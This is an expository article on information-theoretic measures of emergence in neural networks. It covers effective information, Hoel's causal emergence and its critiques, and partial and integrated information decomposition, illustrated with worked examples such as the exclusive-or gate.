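# Measuring causal emergence and synergy inside trained neural networks

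## What is measured when emergence is measured inside a network

Emergence is the appearance, in a whole, of properties that its parts do not have. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) gives the examples of gold, which is shiny although a single gold atom is not, and water, which is wet although a single molecule is not. Since the early 2010s, researchers have tried to measure emergence with information theory, and some have applied these methods to artificial neural networks. Most of this work uses one of two families of measures, both built from entropy and mutual information. The first compares how much causal information a system carries in a fine and in a coarse description. The second takes the information that several parts carry about something and splits it into what is unique to each part, what the parts duplicate, and what only their combination carries.

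### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a variable before looking at it. For a variable X whose values x occur with probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time has about 0.88 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a two-headed coin has none.

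Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* illustrates this with a fair coin that one person flips out of another's sight. If the flipper truthfully reports the result, the listener's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0, so the report carries 1 bit about the coin. If the flipper instead misreports one flip in ten, a listener who hears "heads" can be only 90% sure that the coin landed heads. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the report carries only 0.53 bits.

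Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent, so it detects any kind of dependence, including kinds that a correlation coefficient misses. It is also symmetric, so it can't show which variable affects the other. A report of a coin flip carries information about how the coin landed but has no effect on it. A causal measure needs further evidence, usually from an experiment that sets one variable and observes the other.

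### The exclusive-or example

The exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they agree, is the standard example of a whole that carries more information than its parts. Williams and Beer (2010) use it to introduce their theory in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*.

| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
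| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the two inputs are independent fair coin flips. The output is then 1 half of the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. Learning that A is 1 rules out the top two rows, but the outputs in the bottom two are one 1 and one 0, so the uncertainty is still 1 bit. Input A therefore carries 0 bits about the output, and the same is true of B. Together they carry 1 bit, because knowing both inputs determines the output.

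In the exclusive-or case, each input alone carries 0 bits about the output and the pair carries 1, so the sum of the parts is too low. The sum can also be too high. If A, B and the output are all copies of a single coin flip, each input carries 1 bit, so the sum is 2, but the pair still carries only 1. Williams and Beer call the information in the exclusive-or case synergistic and the information in the copies redundant. Information that only one input carries is unique. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, compare the inputs to a pair of eyes. Colour is redundant because either eye can see it alone, whereas stereoscopic depth is synergistic because it needs both eyes.

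The zeros in the table depend on both the gate and the fair coin flips that set its inputs. If A is instead 1 nine times in ten and B stays a fair flip, the output is the opposite of B nine times in ten. B alone then carries 0.53 bits about the output, the same amount as the unreliable report on the coin, even though the gate hasn't changed. Any measure built on mutual information is sensitive to the input distribution in this way, so results for networks depend heavily on which inputs or internal states the analyst feeds in.

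### The parts of a network

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs suit its task. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel, 2020) analyzes neurons and layers in small networks that classify images or flowers, the widest layer of which had 25 neurons.

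Large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, have more structure. Nearly all are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token and passes it through a stack of blocks, each of which adds something to it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, write the step as

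h(l+1) = h(l) + attention(h(l)) + MLP(h(l)),

where h(l) is the vector on entering block l. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and several attention heads, each with its own weights, contribute to it in parallel. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is an ordinary stack of neuron layers that works on one token at a time. Some models have many such stacks side by side, called experts, and a learned router that sends each token to a few of them; these are mixture-of-experts models.

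Each head outputs a vector, so an analyst who wants one number per head has to compute it from that vector. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) had language models generate 100-token responses and recorded the length (L2 norm) of each head's output at every token. They did the same for experts. The norm measures the size of a contribution but not its direction, so two contributions of equal size pointing in opposite directions get the same value.

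### Micro-units, coarse-graining and macrovariables

Micro-units are the parts an analysis starts from. The choice depends on the analysis. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treat an attention head as a micro-unit, although it could be broken down much further. A coarse-graining is a rule that maps micro-states to macro-states, and a macrovariable is a quantity, computed from the micro-units, that describes the system in less detail. For example, a layer of four neurons, each either on or off, has 16 micro-states. Counting how many neurons are on is a coarse-graining with five macro-states, 0 to 4, and the count is a macrovariable. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives temperature as a familiar example from physics, a single number that stays the same under countless rearrangements of the molecules.

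The micro-state always determines the macro-state, a relation philosophers call supervenience, but the reverse is usually not true. Both senses of causal emergence described below assume supervenience, and neither requires the macrovariable to be anything beyond the neurons.

The micro and macro levels can refer to amounts of input rather than to smaller and larger parts of the network. Chen and colleagues take single tokens as the micro level and a whole sequence as the macro level. For each block, they estimate the mutual information between its input and output vectors at the last token of a sequence, then subtract the average mutual information for the same tokens fed to the model one at a time. This difference measures what context adds, and the results do not transfer to questions about heads or neurons.

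### Two senses of causal emergence

In Hoel's sense, causal emergence occurs when a coarse-grained description of a system is causally more informative than the fine-grained one. Hoel measures this with effective information (EI), the mutual information between a system's state and its effects when an experimenter sets the state at random, with all states equally likely. More states allow a higher EI. An on/off switch that perfectly controls a lamp has an EI of 1 bit, while a dial with 256 settings that perfectly controls 256 levels of brightness has an EI of 8 bits. A coarse description has fewer states, so its maximum EI is lower. It can have a higher EI than the fine-grained description only if its states lead to distinct effects much more reliably.

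Hoel shows this with a system of eight states. Seven of them jump at random among themselves, and the eighth always stays put. Knowing which of the seven the system is in does not help predict its next state, and the EI of the fine description is a little over half a bit. Merging the seven into one macro-state leaves two states, each of which completely determines its successor, and EI rises to 1 bit. In *Consilience in Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) examined more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields and found that causal emergence of this kind does not depend on using EI.

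In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) define causal emergence differently. They call a macrovariable causally emergent when it predicts the system's future in a way that no part does alone. Their simplest example is a row of bits in which only the parity, whether the number of 1s is odd or even, tends to persist. Each step produces a random new row that has, for example, a 90% chance of keeping the old row's parity. No single bit carries information about the next row, but the parity carries 0.53 bits about its own next value. For two bits, parity is exclusive-or, so this is the gate from the table spread out over time.

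Rosas and colleagues compare the macrovariable with the parts one by one (or, in a stricter version, with small groups of parts), whereas Hoel compares it with the entire fine-grained description. Hoel's macrovariable can score higher than the micro-state because the experimenter's random settings change with the scale. Under the same settings, nothing computed from the micro-state can carry more information about the future than the micro-state does. In the eight-state system, the state that stays put receives an eighth of the settings in the fine description and half in the coarse one. If the coarse description keeps the original weights, the two descriptions carry exactly the same amount of information. Researchers disagree about whether equal weighting at each scale is the right convention, and the case for EI as a measure of emergence depends on the answer.

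The parity system has causal emergence in Rosas's sense. It has none in Hoel's, because its EI is 0.53 bits both in the full description and for the parity, and no other coarse-graining has a higher EI. The two senses also differ in what they require of a system. Hoel's eight states need not be made of separate units, whereas Rosas and colleagues prove that their kind of emergence requires at least two. A statement that a network "shows causal emergence" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which sense is meant.

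*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) is one attempt to join the two approaches. It splits EI itself into unique and synergistic contributions and treats coarse-graining as a step that absorbs synergy among micro-units into macrovariables. Mediano and colleagues point out that the formulas in the Rosas tradition support a causal reading if the probabilities come from interventions and some further conditions hold, and otherwise describe predictive ability. When the formulas are applied to recordings of a language model answering prompts, they describe predictive ability.

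### Why look inside the network

In AI research, "emergence" came to describe how test scores change with model size. Jason Wei and colleagues in 2022 defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolation. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. Later work disputed how many such jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. Krakauer and colleagues make the more basic objection that even a real jump in accuracy is evidence of emergence only if new coarse-grained representations have formed inside the network and account for the performance.

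In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose that behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This internal criterion is testable, and a system can fail it. It is plausible as a necessary condition, but a single exclusive-or gate meets it, so a positive result doesn't show whether the network can do anything interesting. Krakauer and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for measures of causal emergence. Every engineered system has to screen off irrelevant microscopic detail, so causal emergence should also appear in calculators, which few people would call emergent.

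Mattsson and colleagues used EI for a different purpose, to understand why networks generalise, or perform well on data they never trained on. The mutual information between a network's neurons and a data set changes with the data set, and they argued that generalisation must depend on something fixed, namely how each layer transforms any input it receives. They therefore fed the layers random noise instead of real images.

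### The decisions behind a number

Riedl and Rosas note that the theory does not specify the parts, the target, the timescale or the definition of redundancy. Anyone measuring a network has to choose these and several other things, and each choice can change the result, as biasing one input did for the exclusive-or gate.

| Decision | What the analyst has to settle |
|---|---|
| Measure | EI at two scales, or a decomposition into redundant, unique and synergistic information; for a decomposition, also a definition of redundancy |
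| Units | Neurons, heads, experts, layers or tokens, and which number stands for each |
| Grouping | Which units or states to merge into a macrovariable, and which sets of units to analyse together |
| Time | Whether "next" means the next layer, the next token or a later stage of training |
| Interventions | Random settings, as in Mattsson and colleagues, or the states that ordinary inputs produce, as in Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues |
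| Estimator | How to get from samples to bits: Mattsson and colleagues sorted activations into bins and used 10 million noise samples; Chen and colleagues trained a separate network on about 300,000 sequences |
| Comparison data | What the measure returns on shuffled recordings or on an untrained network |

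## Computing effective information and comparing two scales

Computing effective information requires a list of a system's possible states and the probability of moving from each state to every other. If the next state depends only on the present one, the system is a Markov chain, and the table of these probabilities is its transition matrix. Each row gives the probabilities of the possible next states for one present state.

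Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns developed EI in the early 2000s to measure the causal influence of one part of a system on another. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi applied it to whole systems in 2013. According to Hoel, they used networks of logic gates to show that a coarse description of a system can have a higher EI than the fine one, which began the theory of causal emergence.

### The formula and its two components

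For a chain with n states, the experimenter sets each state with probability 1/n and records the state that follows. Call the state that was set C and its effect E. Then

EI = H(E) − H(E|C).

H(E) is the entropy of the effects across all settings together, and H(E|C) is the average entropy of a single row. Both are at most log₂ n, and dividing by that maximum gives two coefficients between 0 and 1:

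determinism = 1 − H(E|C) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n

EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy).

Noise lowers determinism, and degeneracy rises when many states lead to the same effects. Hoel defines effectiveness as the determinism coefficient minus the degeneracy coefficient. Effectiveness equals 1 only when every state has a single effect that no other state shares.

In Hoel's eight-state chain, seven states jump at random among themselves and the eighth stays put. Each of the first seven rows has an entropy of log₂ 7, about 2.807 bits, and the last row has none, so the average is (7/8)·log₂ 7, or 2.456 bits. Over all settings, each of the eight states is equally likely to come next, which makes H(E) 3 bits. Therefore

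EI = 3 − (7/8)·log₂ 7 = 0.544 bits,

with a determinism of 0.181 and a degeneracy of 0.

*Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* (Aaronson, 2017) uses a variant in which the first seven states all lead to state 1. Nothing is random in this chain, so its determinism is 1, but its degeneracy is 0.819 and its EI is again 0.544 bits. Convergence is more relevant than randomness for a neural network that always computes the same output from the same input. Hoel gives a larger example, a network of six AND gates with no noise. Many of its 64 states lead to the same successor, so its EI is 2.43 bits out of a possible 6. The best coarse description has an EI of 3 bits.

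### From the fine description to the coarse one

Coarse-graining a chain sorts its micro-states into groups, called macro-states. To set a macro-state, the experimenter sets each micro-state in the group equally often. Adding up the probabilities of landing in each group gives the coarse transition matrix. The EI formula then takes this matrix, with all macro-states equally likely. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) still uses this procedure.

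Let A be the group of seven states and B the eighth state alone. A always leads to A and B always leads to B, so the coarse chain has an EI of 1 bit, a gain of 0.456 bits. Grouping lowers the factor log₂ n from 3 to 1 but raises effectiveness from 0.181 to 1, so their product increases. The seven rows don't have to be identical for EI to rise. In another of Hoel's examples they all differ, and the same grouping raises EI from 0.81 bits to 1.

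Most groupings do worse. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, describes a small network of on/off units with an EI of 1.15 bits. One grouping raises the EI to 1.55 bits, and another lowers it to 0.18. Checking every grouping to find the best one is practical only for very small systems. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) notes that eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. The 16 states of four on/off neurons can be grouped in more than 10 billion ways.

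### The reweighting objection

Switching to the coarse description changes both the states and how often the experimenter sets each one. An analyst can separate the two effects by computing the mutual information between a state and its successor at both scales, using each set of frequencies at each scale.

| Description | How often each state is set | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Eight states | 1/8 each | 0.544 bits |
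| Two groups | 7/8 for A, 1/8 for B | 0.544 bits |
| Two groups | 1/2 each | 1 bit |
| Eight states | 1/14 for each of the seven, 1/2 for the eighth | 1 bit |

Changing the weights adds 0.456 bits whether or not anyone groups the states, so the whole gain comes from the reweighting.

This agrees with a theorem, the data-processing inequality, according to which no calculation performed on a variable, such as sorting micro-states into groups, can increase the information it carries about something else. Aaronson used the theorem against causal emergence, in an argument with four premises:

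1. EI at each scale is the mutual information between state and effect when that scale's own states are equally likely.
2. If the groups differ in size, equal weights on the micro-states produce unequal weights on the macro-states.
3. A comparison between scales is fair only if the macro weights are the ones that the micro weights produce.
4. Under such matched weights, the data-processing inequality rules out a gain at the coarse scale.

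A higher EI at the coarse scale therefore reflects a different set of experiments and is not evidence that the coarse description contains extra causal information. The replies dispute the requirement that the weights match, which is the only part of the argument that is not a definition or mathematics. The argument also provides a simple check on published results, because EI cannot rise when all groups are the same size. In that case, equal weights at one scale are also equal weights at the other.

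Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that setting a macrovariable is ambiguous. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* illustrates this ambiguity with total cholesterol. A medium total can consist of different mixtures of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Giving a patient medium total cholesterol therefore has no definite effect until someone specifies the mixture. Hoel's procedure specifies one by giving each micro-state equal weight, but nothing in the system singles out that choice.

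A search for the highest EI does not always avoid ambiguous groups, even though mixing different effects makes the outcome less certain. Suppose that state 7 in the eight-state chain moves to state 8 half of the time and otherwise jumps among the seven as before. Setting A through state 7 now leads to B half of the time, while setting it through any other member never does. The grouping into A and B still has a higher EI than the fine description, at 0.81 bits compared with 0.57.

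Eberhardt and Lee also require that coarse-graining a system and then skipping a time step give the same model as doing the two in reverse order. In Hoel's framework it may not, because the states in a group start out equally likely but often aren't equally likely one step later. Eberhardt and Lee trace both problems to the averaging steps and to a uniform distribution that does not come from the system itself.

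Dewhurst's *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020) accepts EI as a useful measure but disputes the name "causal emergence". He also took up this question in *Causal emergence from effective information* (2021). Setting a macro-state requires setting some micro-state, so each macro experiment is also a micro experiment, with the same physical consequences. Grouping the states changes only how those consequences are described. Dewhurst concludes that EI can identify the description that best supports prediction and control, which is emergence in an epistemic sense, but that it gives no evidence of new causal powers at the higher level. This conclusion would hold even if there were no disagreement about the weights.

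### Channel capacity, light switches and other measures

Hoel defends unequal weighting mainly by appealing to communication theory. The amount of information a noisy channel carries depends on how often the sender uses each input, and its capacity is the most it can carry under any input distribution. Hoel treats interventions as inputs and effects as outputs, which makes a coarse description a kind of code. In a four-state version of the chain, the system moves at random among three states but stays in the fourth once there. A sender who gives each state its own two-bit label can transmit a 12-bit message in six steps, but with many errors, because the receiver can't tell which of the three noisy states the sender chose. A sender who only distinguishes the group of three from the fourth needs 12 steps to transmit the message but makes no errors.

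The analogy explains where the number comes from, since 1 bit is exactly the capacity of the eight-state chain. But that capacity is a property of the fine-grained matrix. The last row of the table reaches it without any grouping, and Hoel acknowledges that no macro model can exceed it. The argument shows that macro-states can be an efficient choice of experiments, but not that the fine description is missing anything.

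Hoel answered Aaronson in *A primer on causal emergence* (2021). He argues that with matched weights, nobody could state how strongly a light switch controls a bulb without counting the microscopic arrangements that make up "up" and "down". The eight-state chain supports his argument. If it had 1,024 states, with 1,023 of them jumping at random among themselves, A would still always lead to A and B to B. But with matched weights, the information would drop from 0.544 bits to 0.011 because the experimenter would almost never set B.

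This is a good reason to use equal weights when measuring a macro relation by itself, but a weaker reason to subtract a micro value obtained with other weights and attribute the difference to scale. Hoel thinks critics must either accept the comparison or give up comparing scales, while Aaronson still holds that the macro weights should follow from the micro ones. A reviewer of Eberhardt and Lee's article considered equal weighting acceptable for studying what a mechanism could do under intervention, but unsuitable for studying the activity a system actually displays. That distinction matters for a trained network because equal weighting includes states that no real input produces.

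Another defence is that causal emergence does not depend on using EI. Comolatti and Hoel first reported this in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022). They built a chain of 16 states in two groups of eight, in which every state leads to some state in the opposite group. At the coarse scale, the system alternates perfectly between the groups, however noisy the transitions between individual states are. They weighted the states in three ways: equally, by how often the system visits them in the long run, and by taking only states close to the actual one. Every measure showed causal emergence in at least some conditions. The only combination of measure and weighting that did not was average EI with the long-run frequencies, which is ordinary mutual information and therefore subject to the data-processing inequality. Comolatti and Hoel reply that mutual information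 isn't a measure of causation, and they describe EI as the most conservative of the measures they tested.

Many of the other measures can rise under matched weights because they are not amounts of information. One, proposed by the philosopher Ellery Eells, is the probability of an effect given the cause minus its probability given some other cause. In the eight-state chain, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 1/7, while A leads to A with certainty. Part of that difference arises because A includes seven states, and reaching any one of them is easier than reaching state 2 specifically. Agreement among measures that all give higher values to broader outcomes is therefore limited evidence that the coarse level has more causal power.

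### Causal Emergence 2.0

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) replaces the comparison of EI values with a measure based on a cause's sufficiency and necessity. The sufficiency of a cause for an effect is the probability of the effect given the cause, and its necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect given the other possible causes. Hoel averages both over all transitions, adds the averages and subtracts 1, so a perfect one-to-one system gets a value of 1. An alternative version uses determinism minus degeneracy, which equals effectiveness in the earlier theory (EI divided by log₂ n).

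The original theory picked a single best scale. The 2025 version follows a path from the fine description to a coarse one, merging more states at each step, and assigns each scale the increase in effectiveness it adds. Groupings count only if they reproduce the dynamics of the micro level. To check this, Hoel starts random walkers in every state and requires that their movements over the next five steps agree at both scales. The path ends at the grouping with the highest effectiveness or, if several tie, at the one that merges the fewest states. In one example with eight states, four of them interchangeable, effectiveness rises from about 0.66 to 1 as those four merge, and further merging adds nothing. The total increase, 0.33, is the system's causal emergence.

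Hoel also measures how evenly the increases are spread along the path by taking their entropy, and calls this entropy emergent complexity. In a system of two uniform blocks of states, most of the gain comes at the final merger, and the emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In a similar system with extra structure inside the blocks, it is 2.07 bits. These values depend on the path, and many paths can connect the same fine and coarse descriptions. Hoel lists this as a limitation, and *Engineering Emergence* uses the full set of groupings instead.

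Hoel writes that gains in the new measure do not require equal weighting at each scale. The eight-state chain is consistent with this, since its effectiveness still rises from 0.181 to 0.544 with the original weights of 7/8 and 1/8. The objection that gains come only from reweighting therefore does not apply to Causal Emergence 2.0. But the chain carries 0.544 bits at both scales, and effectiveness rises only because the analyst divides by log₂ 8 = 3 at the fine scale and by log₂ 2 = 1 at the coarse scale.

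Hoel's demonstration has the same feature. Eight states form two blocks of four, and each state jumps at random within its block. The blocks are equal in size, so the weights match, and EI is 1 bit at both scales. Hoel regards the absence of a gain as a failure of the original theory, since effectiveness rises from 1/3 to 1 under the new one. The version based on sufficiency and necessity, which involves no logarithm, rises from 1/7 to 1, mainly because sufficiency goes from 1/4 to 1 when the outcome widens from one state to a block of four.

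The new theory therefore compares how reliable the causal relations are at each scale, relative to the number of alternatives that the scale distinguishes. An engineer choosing which variables to control may want this comparison. However, it does not penalize discarding distinctions. For example, if each of eight states always transitions to itself, grouping them into two blocks reduces the information from 3 bits to 1, but effectiveness stays at 1. Hoel suggests restoring the size factor when an analyst wants a single detailed scale.

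Hoel proposes deep neural networks as one application. He thinks every large system with enough structure might have some coarse description whose value is close to 1. If so, the total causal emergence of a large network would be roughly 1 minus its micro-level value, which an analyst can compute without finding a macrovariable.

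## Splitting information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts

Partial information decomposition (PID) stays at one scale and asks how several variables, called sources, divide the information they carry about another variable, the target. With two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, there are four terms: redundant information (Red), the unique information of each source (Un₁ and Un₂) and synergistic information (Syn). Three equations connect them to quantities that an analyst can compute:

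I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third gives

Syn − Red = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y),

so the data determine how far synergy exceeds redundancy, but not the size of either. Adding 0.1 bits to both and taking 0.1 bits from each unique term satisfies the equations equally well.

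In simple cases, requiring every term to be non-negative removes this freedom. The exclusive-or gate then has 1 bit of synergy and nothing else, and three copies of one coin flip have 1 bit of redundancy. But suppose that X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and the target is the pair (X₁,X₂). Each source carries 1 bit about the target and together they carry 2, so synergy and redundancy are equal. Each source could have 1 unique bit, or there could be 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit. Both answers fit, as does any mixture of them, and classical information theory offers no way to choose. Most disputes about PID have centred on this system, which is called the two-bit copy.

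### Two redundancy functions

An analyst gets the missing equation by adopting a redundancy function, which is a definition of how much information the sources share. Williams and Beer proposed the first, I_min. For each outcome y of the target, it takes whichever source is less informative about that outcome, and then averages over outcomes:

I_min = Σ p(y) · min[i(X₁;y), i(X₂;y)],

where i(X;y) = Σ p(x|y) log₂[p(y|x)/p(y)] is the information that source X gives about y on average. Minimum mutual information (MMI), which Adam Barrett introduced for Gaussian (normally distributed) variables, averages first and takes the minimum afterwards:

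Red = min[I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)].

Suppose Y is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, X₁ indicates only whether Y is 1, and X₂ indicates only whether Y is 2. Each source carries 0.918 bits about Y, and together they carry 1.585 bits.

| Redundancy function | Red | Un₁ | Un₂ | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| MMI | 0.918 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |

The synergy doubles even though the data are the same. MMI always assigns no unique information to the source that is less informative about the target. If two sources are equally informative, it assigns none to either, even when they carry different information. Riedl and Rosas note that for non-Gaussian data, MMI may be inappropriate but still gives an upper bound on redundancy. The data determine the difference between synergy and redundancy, so MMI then also gives the largest synergy the data allow.

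In the two-bit copy, I_min and MMI both give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, although the sources are independent. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) recounts Harder and colleagues' objection that I_min measures whether the sources provide the same amount of information, not whether they provide the same information. MMI has the same defect. Finn and Lizier defended non-zero redundancy, arguing that two independent sources can still rule out the same share of the possibilities.

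MMI is popular because it is easy to compute and because it gives the same decomposition as I_min and two other well-known functions for two Gaussian sources and a single Gaussian target variable. The second reason is weaker when the target is the joint future of two units, because that target consists of two variables.

### Axioms that cannot all hold

Researchers have tried to choose a redundancy function by listing properties, often called axioms, that a good one should have. Liardi and colleagues checked 19 functions against 20 such properties. No function has all 20, and none could, because some of the properties conflict. Rauh and colleagues gave the first proof of a conflict among some of the most natural properties in 2014.

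Later work sharpened the result. One of the conflicting properties is independent identity, which requires the redundancy in the two-bit copy to be zero when the sources are independent. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the standard counterexample, in which the three sources are two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or, and the target is all three together. Any two sources determine the third, so the target contains only 2 bits. Each source carries 1 bit about it. Any two sources are also independent, so each pair forms a two-bit copy, and independent identity requires that the pair share no information about the target. The three sources would then contribute 3 separate bits to a target that contains only 2.

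*The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) concludes that the terms of a decomposition should not have to add up to the total. Liardi and colleagues reply that the contradiction arises only if every term must also be non-negative. An analyst can therefore avoid it by accepting negative terms, which are usually taken as a sign that a source is misleading about the target. The analyst can also give up independent identity, as MMI does, or let the decomposition depend on how the target's outcomes are labelled. This last option is available because the proof depends on treating a three-bit target as a two-bit one.

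With only two sources, all the properties in the review are compatible except the target chain rule. Under the chain rule for mutual information, the information about a pair of variables is the information about the first plus the information about the second given the first. Redundancy can't obey such a rule without violating the basic axioms of Williams and Beer. In the two-bit copy, applying the rule to the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂ first gives 1 bit of redundancy, because each source determines the other once the exclusive-or is known, while starting with X₁ gives 0. Redundancy about the joint future of two units therefore can't be calculated by adding the contributions of each unit in turn.

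The number of terms also grows quickly, from 18 with three sources to 166 with four and 7,579 with five. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable with six or more. Studies of networks with hundreds of units therefore usually decompose small groups of units and average the results.

### Adding time

If the sources are the present states of two units and the target is their joint next state, PID shows which unit the information comes from but not which unit it goes to. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) classifies the information at both time steps. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of the four kinds of information in the present with each of the four kinds at the next step, which gives 16 terms. For example, Syn→Un₁ is information that only the two units together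 carry now and that only unit 1 carries at the next step. The article sorts the terms into six modes.

| Mode | Terms | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Red→Red, Un₁→Un₁, Un₂→Un₂, Syn→Syn | Information stays where it was |
| Copy | Un₁→Red, Un₂→Red | One unit's information spreads to both |
| Transfer | Un₁→Un₂, Un₂→Un₁ | Information moves from one unit to the other |
| Erasure | Red→Un₁, Red→Un₂ | One of two duplicates disappears |
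| Downward causation | Syn→Un₁, Syn→Un₂, Syn→Red | A joint property shapes the future of single units |
| Upward causation | Un₁→Syn, Un₂→Syn, Red→Syn | Single units shape a future joint property |

Rosas and colleagues use the term causal decoupling for Syn→Syn, synergy that persists as synergy, because the joint property continues without showing up in any single unit. Causal decoupling and downward causation together make up what they call a system's emergence capacity, the total synergistic information its present state carries about its future. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* objects that their index of downward causation does not specify which unit the whole affects. In one of its examples, the whole affects the first unit but not the second or third.

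Applied papers do not always distinguish the modes. *Decomposing past and future* (Varley, 2023) lists Un₁→Red and Un₂→Red as both copying and upward causation, but upward causation should be Un₁→Syn and Un₂→Syn. The arrows are therefore a safer basis than the names for comparing results across papers.

Three small systems show why the distinctions are useful. In the first, unit 2 copies the last state of unit 1. In the second, unit 1 becomes the exclusive-or of both units' last states. In the third, the units take random values that preserve their joint parity. All other values are independent fair coin flips. Whole-minus-sum integrated information, an older measure, is the information that the pair carries about its next state minus the sum of what each unit carries about its own next state. It is 1 bit in all three systems, but ΦID assigns that bit to Un₁→Un₂ in the first, Syn→Un₁ in the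 second and Syn→Syn in the third.

Solving for 16 terms takes 16 equations. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same article, lists them. Nine give the ordinary mutual information between the present state of unit 1, unit 2 or the pair and the next state of unit 1, unit 2 or the pair. Six give PID redundancies. Three of these measure what the two present states share about the next state of unit 1, of unit 2 and of the pair, and the other three measure what the two next states share about the present state of each. The last equation gives the double redundancy, Red→Red, which the MMI version sets to the smallest of the four mutual informations between a single present state and a single next state. Seven of the 16 equations depend on the choice of redundancy function.

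Mediano and colleagues compare that choice to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, where an analyst should check whether a different prior would change the conclusions. In practice, the options are limited because existing methods for computing ΦID work only for Gaussian or discrete systems, as Galeano Munoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIPHINE*. They propose a neural network estimator for other systems.

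### Two units that never interact

A simple way to test a measure of synergy is to apply it to a system that has none. Suppose two units are completely independent and each carries c bits about its own next state. The pair then carries 2c bits about its joint future. The natural decomposition is c bits of Un₁→Un₁, c bits of Un₂→Un₂ and zero for every other term.

MMI gives a different answer:

1. Neither unit carries information about the other's next state, so the smallest of the four single-unit mutual informations is 0. That makes Red→Red 0.
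2. The redundancy about either unit's next state is min(c, 0) = 0. Red→Un₁ and Red→Un₂ are therefore 0 as well.
3. Each unit carries c bits about the joint next state, so the redundancy about the joint state is min(c, c) = c. The first two steps have ruled out every other place for these c bits, so they must go to Red→Syn. The same reasoning with past and future exchanged gives Syn→Red = c.
4. Unit 1 carries c bits about its own next state, so Un₁→Un₁ = c, and likewise Un₂→Un₂ = c. The two transfer terms are 0.
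5. Unit 1 carries only c bits about the joint next state, but Red→Syn and Un₁→Un₁ already add up to 2c. Un₁→Syn has to be −c to compensate. Un₂→Syn, Syn→Un₁ and Syn→Un₂ are −c for the same reason.
6. The 15 terms found so far add up to 0, while the total is 2c. The remaining term, Syn→Syn, is therefore 2c.

| Past \ future | Red | Un₁ | Un₂ | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| Un₁ | 0 | c | 0 | −c |
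| Un₂ | 0 | 0 | c | −c |
| Syn | c | −c | −c | 2c |

Persistent redundancy is 0 and persistent synergy is 2c, equal to all the information in the system, even though the units never interact. If the units predict their own futures unequally well, persistent synergy is twice the smaller amount. It grows as both units become steadier, whether or not they interact.

The artefact comes from step 3, where the joint future corresponds to the target in the two-bit copy. MMI counts c bits about unit 1 and c bits about unit 2 as the same c bits. If each unit's next state is an exact function of its present one, a redundancy function that satisfies independent identity would return 0 there, and the decomposition would have no synergy. Liardi and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which two time series predict themselves well but are only weakly correlated with each other. They expect high unique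 information and low redundancy, which falls to zero when the series are independent. They suggest that analysts of time series first decide what independent sources should contribute, because that narrows the choice of redundancy function.

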